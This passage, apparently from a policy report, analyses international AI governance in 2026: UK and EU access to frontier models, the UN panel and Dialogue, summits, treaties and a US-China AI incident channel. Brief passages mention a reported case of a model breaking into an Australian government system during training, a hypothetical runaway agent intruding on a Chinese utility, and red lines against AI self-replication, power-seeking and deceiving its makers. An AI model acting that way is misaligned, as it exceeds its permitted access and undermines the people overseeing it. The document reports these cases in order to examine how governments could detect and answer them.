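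The same committee asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October what they would do if British agencies warned them that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's representative said the company could pause training or deployment if it controlled the model. Anthropic's representative said it would withdraw a model if an agency presented convincing evidence, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* (2026). In both cases, the company would judge the evidence itself.

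In November the committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* lists ten gaps the committee found, including the lack of legal powers to access models. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from the institute, that could delay or prohibit a release. Such a law would strengthen Britain's position with the companies, but not with the US government.

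### Promises to let evaluators in

On 29 September 2026, five days after Politico's report, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, as Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor checks a company's controls rather than measuring what a model can do, which is an institute's job.

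Some developers have offered closer access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to accepting them whether or not others did, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November OpenAI had introduced what the newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI #195*, called "somewhat embedded evaluators".

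Unlike an institute that waits for an invitation, an embedded evaluator could learn about models that a company uses internally and has never announced. But as long as the arrangement is voluntary, the company can choose the evaluators, limit what they may publish and ask them to leave. Foreign evaluators would also be vulnerable to another American directive, since the one in June applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

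The Obernolte-Trahan bill in the US Congress would replace some of this goodwill with law. Licensed private verifiers would monitor the most powerful models and report to the US center at least twice a year. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. The government would still set the standard, and a court would make the final decision.

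### Model access on the seven dimensions

The British and European arrangements differ enough to need separate columns. The answers describe access to American frontier models in late 2026.

| Dimension | UK institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical scope | Networked: foreign companies control access alongside two national governments | Mixed: an EU body shares authority over AI with national governments |
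| Functional scope | Networked: testing, regulation and export control are in separate hands | Mixed: one office supervises general-purpose models, but national authorities apply many other AI rules |
| Resources | Networked: developers supply models and computing power, and the institute supplies testers and security expertise | Mixed: the Commission has staff and legal powers, but developers hold the models |
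| Interests | Networked: each developer and government can put its own interest first | Mixed: common rules prevail for models on the EU market, but developers can stay out |
| Norms | Mixed: voluntary cooperation, but also American claims to authority over American companies | State-centred: legal duties and official supervision |
| Decision-making | Mixed: developers and the institute negotiate, but Washington can overrule them | State-centred: the Commission can demand access |
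| Implementation | Networked: nobody in Britain can compel a developer | State-centred: the Commission can fine a developer that refuses |

The answer for Britain on decision-making is the most debatable. Until June 2026, "networked" would have been reasonable, because companies and institutes negotiated access and neither could give the other orders. The June directive showed that the US government could order a developer to cut off foreign users, and the September request suggests that asking may sometimes be enough. If Britain passes the law that the committee wants, its answer on implementation will move closer to the European one, but the US government will still be able to overrule an agreement between a developer and the institute.

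## How do states settle AI questions in the United Nations, at summits and in treaties?

The UN General Assembly has a voting rule that all its members accept, which climate negotiators and the Network lack. Each of the 193 member states has one vote. Most proposals need a simple majority of those present and voting, and important ones need two-thirds. The Assembly's resolutions seldom bind governments, but it can set up UN bodies and decide who sits on them, and it has done both for AI.

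### How the General Assembly created two AI bodies

In September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. In it, governments promised a scientific panel on AI and a forum for discussing how to govern the technology. Costa Rica and Spain then led months of talks on the details. *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger Over Inclusion* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025) calls these talks difficult. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that a June 2025 draft contained less detail about both bodies than earlier versions and made clear that the panel's report must be "non-prescriptive". The panel may therefore describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it.

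The Assembly adopted the resolution on 26 August 2025 without a vote. One government's objection would not have stopped it, because the supporters could have called a vote and would almost certainly have won. The United States let the AI resolution pass, though it was willing to oppose a resolution alone that day. At the same meeting, it demanded a vote on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

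The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and none may work for the UN. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General had to hold an open call and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations.

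The United Nations' *FAQ* reports that more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, so the Secretary-General's office chose roughly one applicant in 65. This selection was probably the most influential step in the process. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so a government that disliked one name had to either accept it or withhold support from all forty.

The General Assembly appointed the artificial intelligence panel on 12 February 2026, in a vote requested by the United States. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records 117 votes in favour and 2 against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, who it said had close links to Russian institutions,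 including a large state-owned bank.

The American representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted" and called both new bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The resolution had not changed since August, so either American policy had hardened or the United States objected partly to the choice of members. Several governments regretted that there had been a vote at all.

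This is a clear case of a great power trying to block a decision and failing. The United States lost little, since the panel can't require anything of it. By Drezner's account, the United States should then have lost interest in the forum, but it sent a White House adviser to the first Dialogue in July.

### What the Geneva meeting could decide

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The General Assembly had given it no power to adopt anything. Under the resolution, the President of the Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs identify the main topics and afterwards write a summary, which the governments present do not have to approve. Military AI is outside the mandate of both the Dialogue and the panel.

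The UN ambassadors of Estonia and El Salvador co-chaired the 2026 Dialogue. In his closing remarks, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, cited nearly 170 member states and more than 4,200 registered participants, according to the machine transcript in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. The United Nations now gives a figure of 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 attendees, including over 60 ministers. The higher figures probably include people who registered but did not come. By any of these counts, the Dialogue was far larger than the Network, which has ten members.

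Governments could reach some kind of decision next year. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with new co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, an island state of about 50,000 people. The co-chairs must hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas". Companies and charities can contribute, but only governments will take part in the agreement. The results will feed into the Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact, when the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

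Tomas Lamanauskas, deputy head of the UN agency for digital technology, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), said in Geneva that binding global frameworks were essentially out of reach in the present political climate (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

One of the ITU's other methods looks a lot like orchestration. In July the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with the president of Rwanda and the head of the software company Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft. Neither the American nor the Chinese government takes part, and civil society groups complained that they had no seats. The commission cannot make rules, and it is too new to have changed anyone's behaviour.

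The agency's technical standards may matter more. In March 2025 it adopted what it calls the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large models on which other AI products run. A Chinese state-backed academy leads work to turn the standard into a testing system. As in the Network's joint tests, whoever picks the tasks has much influence, so governments have good reason to send engineers to such committees.

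### Did the consultations change the outcome?

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers held six months of regional and online discussions and received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computers, data and trained staff. Most other groups put safety first.

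Comparing the co-chairs' summary with the submissions is one way to see whether the submissions mattered. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four "areas of emerging convergence" identified in the summary: the promise and wider effects of AI; the divides between countries; human rights, especially the protection of children; and the need for international cooperation. Capacity-building, the governments' priority, takes up most of the second area and part of the first, while safety, the priority of most other groups, has no area of its own.

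Five coalitions of civil society groups had also published specific requests in Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026) while the co-chairs were still working on the summary. They asked the co-chairs to call for bans or moratoria on uses such as mass biometric surveillance and AI systems that enable lethal force, and they wanted a "precautionary approach" as the baseline for developing AI. Neither request appears among the four areas.

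Governments also set the meeting's broad agenda. They listed seven subjects in the August 2025 resolution, and the consultations helped to group these under four themes. When the United Nations published the themes, it cited the paragraph of the resolution from which each came.

The submissions may still have had some effect. Human rights got their own area, although the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) notes this omission and adds that the EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI rules grounded in human rights law. Civil society pressed for the same thing and may have helped, but the co-chairs could have reached this result by listening to governments alone.

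At a meeting in Geneva the day after the Dialogue, some participants described the consultations as "more monologue than dialogue" and asked how the organisers had used their submissions, according to Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance*. The consultations widened the discussion, but there is little sign that they changed the outcome, which was only a summary that no government has to follow.

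### Two science reports and who has the last word

Governments have commissioned two international reports on the science of AI, and in both cases scientists control the text.

The older one is the International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. Around 100 experts contribute to its review of what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how to manage them. About 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel that comments on drafts. Australia, for instance, chose a research director from its national science agency, according to the Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025).

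Under the procedures in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), contributors should try to reach consensus, and if they can't, the report can note dissenting views. The interim report of May 2024 recorded, but did not adopt, the view of the Irish member of the advisory panel that its language could make humanity's outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. A government's nominee can therefore object in print, but the writers under Bengio decide what the report says. The second full report came out in February 2026 even though the United States declined to back it.

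The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report* (2026), about a week before the Geneva meeting. The panel's 40 members elected Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize winner, as co-chairs. The United Nations says the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". The report describes its content as a "broad consensus", and no member is expected to endorse every point.

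What the panel does when its members disagree is less clear. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that a plenary of member states sets the IPCC's rules of procedure, whereas the AI panel has to write its own. At the vote in February, Britain's representative urged the new members to agree on how they would manage differences of opinion and to publish the procedure. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its* *Independence*, found no such account in the July report. A reader can't tell whether a contested sentence survived because most members liked it, because a co-chair insisted, or because the objectors ran out of time. (Virginia Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so this is hardly criticism from an opponent of the idea.)

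Governments approve the IPCC's summary line by line and can remove accurate sentences from it. They cannot do this to either AI report, but no government has accepted the reports' findings. A minister who dislikes the UN panel's report can call it the opinion of 40 people, but would find it awkward to reject an IPCC summary that their own delegation had approved.

Governments control almost everything about the UN panel apart from its text. They decided the text's subject and deadline, appoint the panel's members, and can let the panel lapse. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations because these would politicise the panel's work. That may well be the co-chairs' view, but the resolution had already ruled out prescriptive reports.

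Funding and evidence may also influence the panel. It names Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund with roots in the technology industry, as its donors. Tucker and colleagues object that it does not publish the amounts or any conditions attached. They also note that the report warns about safety tests that developers run on their own models, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. They do not claim that anyone has captured the panel. Still, a company can affect a scientific report's contents by choosing which results to publish, even if it never sees a draft.

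The two reports identify many of the same risks. Participants at a forum that Tanner and colleagues describe took this as a sign of growing agreement, but Bengio leads one report and helps to lead the other, which makes the overlap weaker evidence.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits have no charter, fixed membership or permanent staff. The host government chooses the theme, invites the guests and drafts a declaration, which other governments comment on before the leaders arrive. Each government then decides whether to sign. If one refuses, the others can still sign, so the procedure is closer to each government opting in separately than to consensus.

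| Summit | Main text | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power refused |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Leaders' declaration and ministerial statement | 10 countries and the EU signed the first, 27 and the EU the second | China took part but did not sign the ministerial statement |
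| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Nearly 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | No major AI power refused |

The subject of the summits changed with the host. Britain wanted to talk about extreme risks, and the Bletchley Declaration recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". France, which chaired the Paris summit with India, preferred to focus on access, jobs and the environment. India emphasised the spread of AI to poorer countries. The power to draft seems to have mattered more in this series than any objection, though it is easy to overlook because it involves no vote.

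At the Paris summit, the United States and Britain both refused to sign the joint statement, for reasons that sounded nearly opposite. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry. The British government said it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which the government denied. Britain did sign separate texts in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

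The other states issued the Paris statement without the United States, which has most of the leading developers, and the United Kingdom, which has the best-funded testing institute. A year later, both countries signed a declaration in New Delhi that relied on voluntary measures. Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Signing was compatible with that position because the declaration created no governing authority.

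A summit declaration is a political promise. It needs no approval from a parliament, and a government that fails to keep it faces no penalty. In Seoul, for example, ministers said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks ahead of the Paris summit. The Paris statement contained no thresholds, and the governments that had made the promise faced no consequences.

Companies attend the summits and sometimes make pledges, as 16 of them did in Seoul, but they don't sign the governments' declarations. Companies have a similar role at the G7. In June 2026 France invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch with the leaders in Évian. The leaders then adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online. None of the declarations mentioned the G7's own Hiroshima Process for AI developers, although ministers had updated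 its reporting system in May, according to Tanner and colleagues. The lunch gave the executives a chance to persuade the leaders, which may matter a good deal, but no one has documented that it gave them any say over the final wording.

Switzerland will host the next summit in 2027. The Global Network Initiative complains in *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* of a "glaring lack of clarity" about how the UN Dialogue relates to the summits. No institution has the authority to clarify that relationship, which is typical of a regime complex.

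### The Council of Europe convention

A government that has signed but not ratified the Council of Europe's AI convention must at least avoid defeating the convention's purpose, which is a stronger obligation than a summit declaration creates.

The 46 member states, the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, negotiated the convention between 2022 and 2024. Dozens of companies, universities and civil society groups had observer status. In early 2023, reportedly at the request of the United States, the negotiators moved the drafting into a group open only to the EU and states that might join the treaty. Observers could still comment in the full committee, but they could no longer attend when governments bargained over wording.

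The hardest question was whether the duties would cover private companies. The EU wanted them to, while the United States and some others wanted a treaty mainly about public authorities. The negotiators settled on the clause that lets each party choose how to deal with companies. This kept the United States involved long enough to sign the convention on the day it opened for signature in September 2024, but the United States has not ratified it. The negotiators therefore weakened the treaty to suit a country that may never join. The Paris climate negotiators took the same risk when they changed "shall" to "should".

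The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted the final text of the AI convention in May 2024, and it must approve any amendment before the parties can accept it. If Japan or Canada ratifies the convention, it will be able to vote in the conference of the parties but not in the committee. It could still block an amendment by refusing to accept it.

Governments control every formal step of the treaty process. Only the EU had ratified the treaty by October 2026, so parliaments may be the main obstacle. A company opposed to the treaty could lobby governments but could not veto it.

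### Shanghai, Washington and the G20

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. A year later, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish it, according to Tanner and colleagues. The organisation will probably be based in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries build their own AI capabilities.

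The signatories are mainly emerging economies, with few African countries and no Western ones. At a forum that Tanner and colleagues helped to organise, speakers called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The forum's hosts are American and European think tanks, so scepticism was to be expected. But WAICO's published aims are indeed general, and early accounts of the signing do not describe a voting rule, a scale of contributions or terms for admitting new members. Those details will show whether China has just one vote among many or a position that other members can't easily challenge.

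The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to deal with supplies of computer chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners joined in June 2026, bringing the total to 24, and 35 countries including the United States signed a related statement in favour of AI-led growth. After the US government's sudden restriction on Anthropic that month, many members want assurances that they will keep access to American frontier models, which the United States can grant or refuse regardless of any vote.

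Neither club would be a good place to agree on rules that both the United States and China follow. The G20 might be better because both countries belong to it, along with 17 others, the EU and the African Union. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to use it to seek common principles on AI.

The G20 has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. Its presidency sets the agenda, organises the drafting and seeks consensus. In 2019 its leaders welcomed non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's, so Britain's difficulty will be to get agreement on more than a restatement of those principles.

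Consensus in the G20 has also become less reliable. The United States boycotted the November 2025 summit in Johannesburg and objected to a joint declaration being issued in its absence, but South Africa, as host, had one adopted anyway. Trump then said that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 summit in the United States. If one large country objected to a British presidency's AI principles, Britain could try to have them adopted despite the objection. It would gain little if that country were the United States or China, because the other 19 or so members already accept the principles and the developers who matter most would remain outside them.

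### The UN process and the summits on the seven dimensions

The UN column covers the panel and the Dialogue together, because one resolution created both.

| Dimension | UN panel and Dialogue | AI summits |
|---|---|---|
| Geographical scope | Mixed: governments keep authority over AI but have given UN bodies a role | State-centred: all authority stays with national governments |
| Functional scope | Networked: the Dialogue discusses many subjects but coordinates none | Networked: each host picks its own subjects, and other bodies do the regulating |
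| Resources | Mixed: governments provide most of the known funding, but scientists and developers hold the knowledge | Mixed: governments organise the meetings, but companies control the models |
| Interests | Networked: no government has to give up its own priorities | Networked: a government that dislikes the text can decline to sign |
| Norms | Mixed: sovereign equality and help for poorer countries, but also participation by private groups | Mixed: sovereignty, alongside self-regulation by companies |
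| Decision-making | Mixed: governments decide mandates and appointments, but scientists decide what the report contains | State-centred: only governments sign, as formal equals, although the host drafts |
| Implementation | Networked: nobody has to act on the report or the summary | Networked: signatories carry out their promises if they wish |

The UN's answer on decision-making is "mixed" because it combines two very different procedures. Scientists could not have stopped the governments' vote in February 2026, but governments had no power to remove a sentence from the panel's report in July. The consultations before the 2027 review may bring the two procedures together. If governments try to write the panel's findings into their "common understandings", they will have to negotiate the wording. Any government that objects to a finding could then argue against it, which the panel's own procedure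 does not allow.

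## What do the United States and China settle between themselves?

American and Chinese companies train nearly all of the leading AI models, so an agreement between the two governments could cover most frontier development without a UN vote or a summit invitation. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. No company, UN body or testing institute has a formal role in what they agree about AI, which makes this the hardest AI case for the view that networks decide. Private actors could still matter if their advice influenced the agreement or if the governments can't carry it out without them.

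### One meeting and one sentence

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans said afterwards they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had protested against American restrictions, which were mainly limits on the sale of advanced chips. The two sides did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

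The presidents got further on one narrow question. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included this in its account of the meeting. They did not agree on a way to verify compliance. They probably gave up little by promising this, since American policy already required a human "in the loop" for such decisions and neither leader had an obvious reason to let software control his arsenal. They could also keep the promise without anyone else's help, because governments own the weapons.

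### One agreement, two texts

The two governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reports in *美财长大放厥词：AI的最大风险是中国超越美国* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is in charge of economic relations with China and has a large role in AI policy, said in May that he did not think the talks would be happening if China were ahead. He wanted to start from American practices and values and then "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Drezner would expect a great power to talk about standards in this way.

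Before Xi's visit to Washington in September, American negotiators proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, as Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The presidents agreed on a channel, and each government then published its own list of results. Tulsa Today reprints the American list in *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives the Chinese list in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

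| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | Leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |
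| What counts as an incident | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who staffs the channel | Not specified | Not specified |
| What happens after an alert | Not specified | Not specified |

The sentences on the dialogue and the channel are so similar that officials must have drafted them together. Publishing separately allowed each government to keep the word it preferred. The difference is probably harmless, because the Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" (SI) for AI in general. But many researchers reserve the word for systems far more capable than people, and the American text applies it only to "the applicable emerging technologies". An official who did not want to report a break-in by an ordinary model could argue that it was not an SI incident.

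The gaps in the last three rows matter more. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI, or a market crash. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The American proposal before the summit had a rough threshold, a threat to national security, but neither government included it in its text.

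Some of this vagueness may be deliberate. Michael Kratsios, who in New Delhi had rejected global governance of AI, later wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward" it. A detailed duty to report would be easier to mistake for international control than a vague one.

### What happened in Shenzhen

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to discuss how to keep the technology under human judgement, in addition to the exchange on testing. He also said the channel should let each country warn the other about serious incidents involving *its* models (Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026)). On this reading, a model's home country gives the warning. China's public summary did not list testing or human control as subjects (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*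 (2026)), so Bessent was describing what the Americans wanted to discuss.

Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The governments had not announced a separate date for the AI dialogue's November exchange, so this meeting may have replaced it. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

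The next day Bessent told CNBC that there had been an agreement on military AI. *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026) quotes him wording it in three ways that promise different things: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile would break the first promise but probably not the other two. Having a person approve a list of targets in a few seconds might satisfy all three.

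VOA reported that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general sentence about human control, which Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) prints beside Bessent's version. Perhaps Xi accepted a military limit and his officials saw no need to publish it, or perhaps Bessent made a looser conversation sound like a firm commitment. In either case, the agreement is weaker than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons, which both governments put in writing.

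Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans. The Chinese and US militaries both have reasons to avoid strict limits. Liao said that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. In September, the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

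Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would destroy "trillions of dollars of value". Euronews headlined its report *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Agreeing to guardrails with Xi and rejecting global regulation are compatible if Trump objects to rules that a global body makes but not to ones he negotiates himself. He and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times. They could put the military promise in writing there.

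### Did unofficial talks supply the ideas?

Scientists, former officials and company staff from the two countries have also met without authority to commit their governments. Diplomats call this *track two*. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run talks on AI and security since 2019. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led the talks at first. The participants later published a joint glossary of AI terms, which is useful when two governments don't agree on terminology.

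Companies have taken part too. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, and that the American and Chinese governments knew about it.

The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. It brings together policy specialists and senior computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua. In Beijing in March 2024 the participants agreed on five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on their own, or deceive their makers about any of this. In Venice that September they proposed that national safety authorities register models, report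 incidents to one another and agree on *tripwires*, warning signs that would trigger emergency measures. In Shanghai in July 2025 participants called for red lines that other countries could verify.

Some of this resembles what governments later said, but that is weak evidence of influence. China had already said in its Global AI Governance Initiative, published in the same month as the first International Dialogue, October 2023, that AI should always remain under human control. Xi's sentence in Shenzhen therefore most likely repeats Chinese policy. The nuclear promise of 2024 also had an official source, a similar commitment made by the United States, Britain and France in 2022.

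The incident channel is the most likely case of the Venice proposal influencing the two governments, since the proposal came two years earlier. But the proposal called for safety authorities and tripwires, and the governments adopted neither. American officials also had a more obvious model in the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

Experts could have influenced the governments through personal contact instead of texts. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua scholar who has taken part in the International Dialogues, has led a committee that advises the Chinese government on AI governance. No public evidence yet shows whether such advice changed anything, though an early draft or a negotiator's account could. Evidence that it had an effect would still show only that experts supplied an idea the presidents were free to ignore.

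### What the presidents cannot do alone

Trump and Xi can decide without anyone else's help whether to have a communication channel, which ministry answers it and what orders their armed forces receive. Those decisions matter because a working channel is no use if one side refuses to talk. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart even though the telephone link worked.

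A government sending an AI alert also needs information to put in it. Suppose an agent that an American company is training breaks into the computers of a Chinese electricity company. The electricity company sees an intrusion from rented servers, and it may look much the same whether a spy, a criminal or a runaway agent is behind it. To explain the intrusion, an American official has to find out whose model it was, what instructions it had, whether it is still running and whether it has left any code behind, and the developer holds most of that information.

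A similar break-in has already happened to an American ally. According to EconoTimes, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026, during the company's internal training and evaluation. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The Australian authorities could examine their own system, but OpenAI held the records of what it had asked the model to do.

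Beijing would then have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered an attack might also call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that it was unclear how either side would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The Americans could share the logs, or let testers rerun the model under the same conditions to see whether it breaks in without being told to. Either step could expose company secrets and the weaknesses that the agent exploited. The testers would also need a method that both sides trust, and China is not in the Network, where institutes work on such methods. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, suggested to EconoTimes that the two countries begin with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

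The Cold War precedent was easier in this respect. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk a war. That gave them a threshold for notification, and they owned both the weapons and most of the instruments that would detect an accident.

A company does not gain a veto just because a government needs its information, though. Chinese rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. The Trump administration also wants reports from American developers, which know from the June directive what could happen if they refuse. A developer is therefore more likely to weaken the channel by noticing a problem late or describing it too favourably than by openly refusing.

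Both governments may be unable to get the facts if the model is free to download. Many Chinese models are, and anyone can run them on their own computers, where the developer keeps no logs. If a criminal in a third country used one against an American hospital, Bessent's rule would make it China's incident, although Beijing might learn of it from the news. Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack "comes from" Chinese models. His claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of what happened in Australia, and it suggests the two sides would argue about the source of an attack before they discussed what to do.

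### The channel on the seven dimensions

The table covers the dialogue and the incident channel together, as the governments had described them by late November 2026.

| Dimension | US-China dialogue and channel |
|---|---|
| Geographical scope | State-centred: two national governments keep all the authority |
| Functional scope | Mixed: the presidents discuss AI alongside trade and military matters, but chip controls follow a separate course |
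| Resources | Mixed: governments have the communication links and intelligence services, but developers hold the models and logs |
| Interests | Networked: each government pursues its own lead and accepts only limits that suit it |
| Norms | State-centred: both governments act as sovereign states, and Washington rejects any higher authority |
| Decision-making | State-centred: two governments decide as formal equals |
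| Implementation | Networked: neither government can compel the other to send a warning |

The answers that point to networks do not give any private actor a part in the decision, as with the Partnership for Peace. On the blocking test, either president could end the channel by telling his officials not to answer, while a developer could at most leave those officials with little to say. The answer on implementation is based on what the governments have announced, and it could change once they say who must report an incident and how soon.

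## What is gained and lost by giving one body the decision?

The United States and China settled for a direct channel without an organisation behind it. In the same autumn, 20 governments and about 400 scientists called for new international institutions on AI. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew six considerations from the history of trade, environmental and other institutions. They define centralisation as the degree to which an issue falls under one umbrella body. Trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whereas hundreds of separate agreements deal with the environment.

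Whether one body decides is a separate question from whether states decide. The World Association of Nuclear Operators is a central body with no government members, while AI summits have no central body and only governments sign their declarations.

### Power and participation

A strong central body can influence even treaties on other subjects. Cihon and colleagues note that environmental negotiators have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. Separate bodies, though, can work against each other. For years, the Montreal Protocol encouraged companies to switch to HFCs, which are greenhouse gases, while the climate treaties aimed to limit warming.

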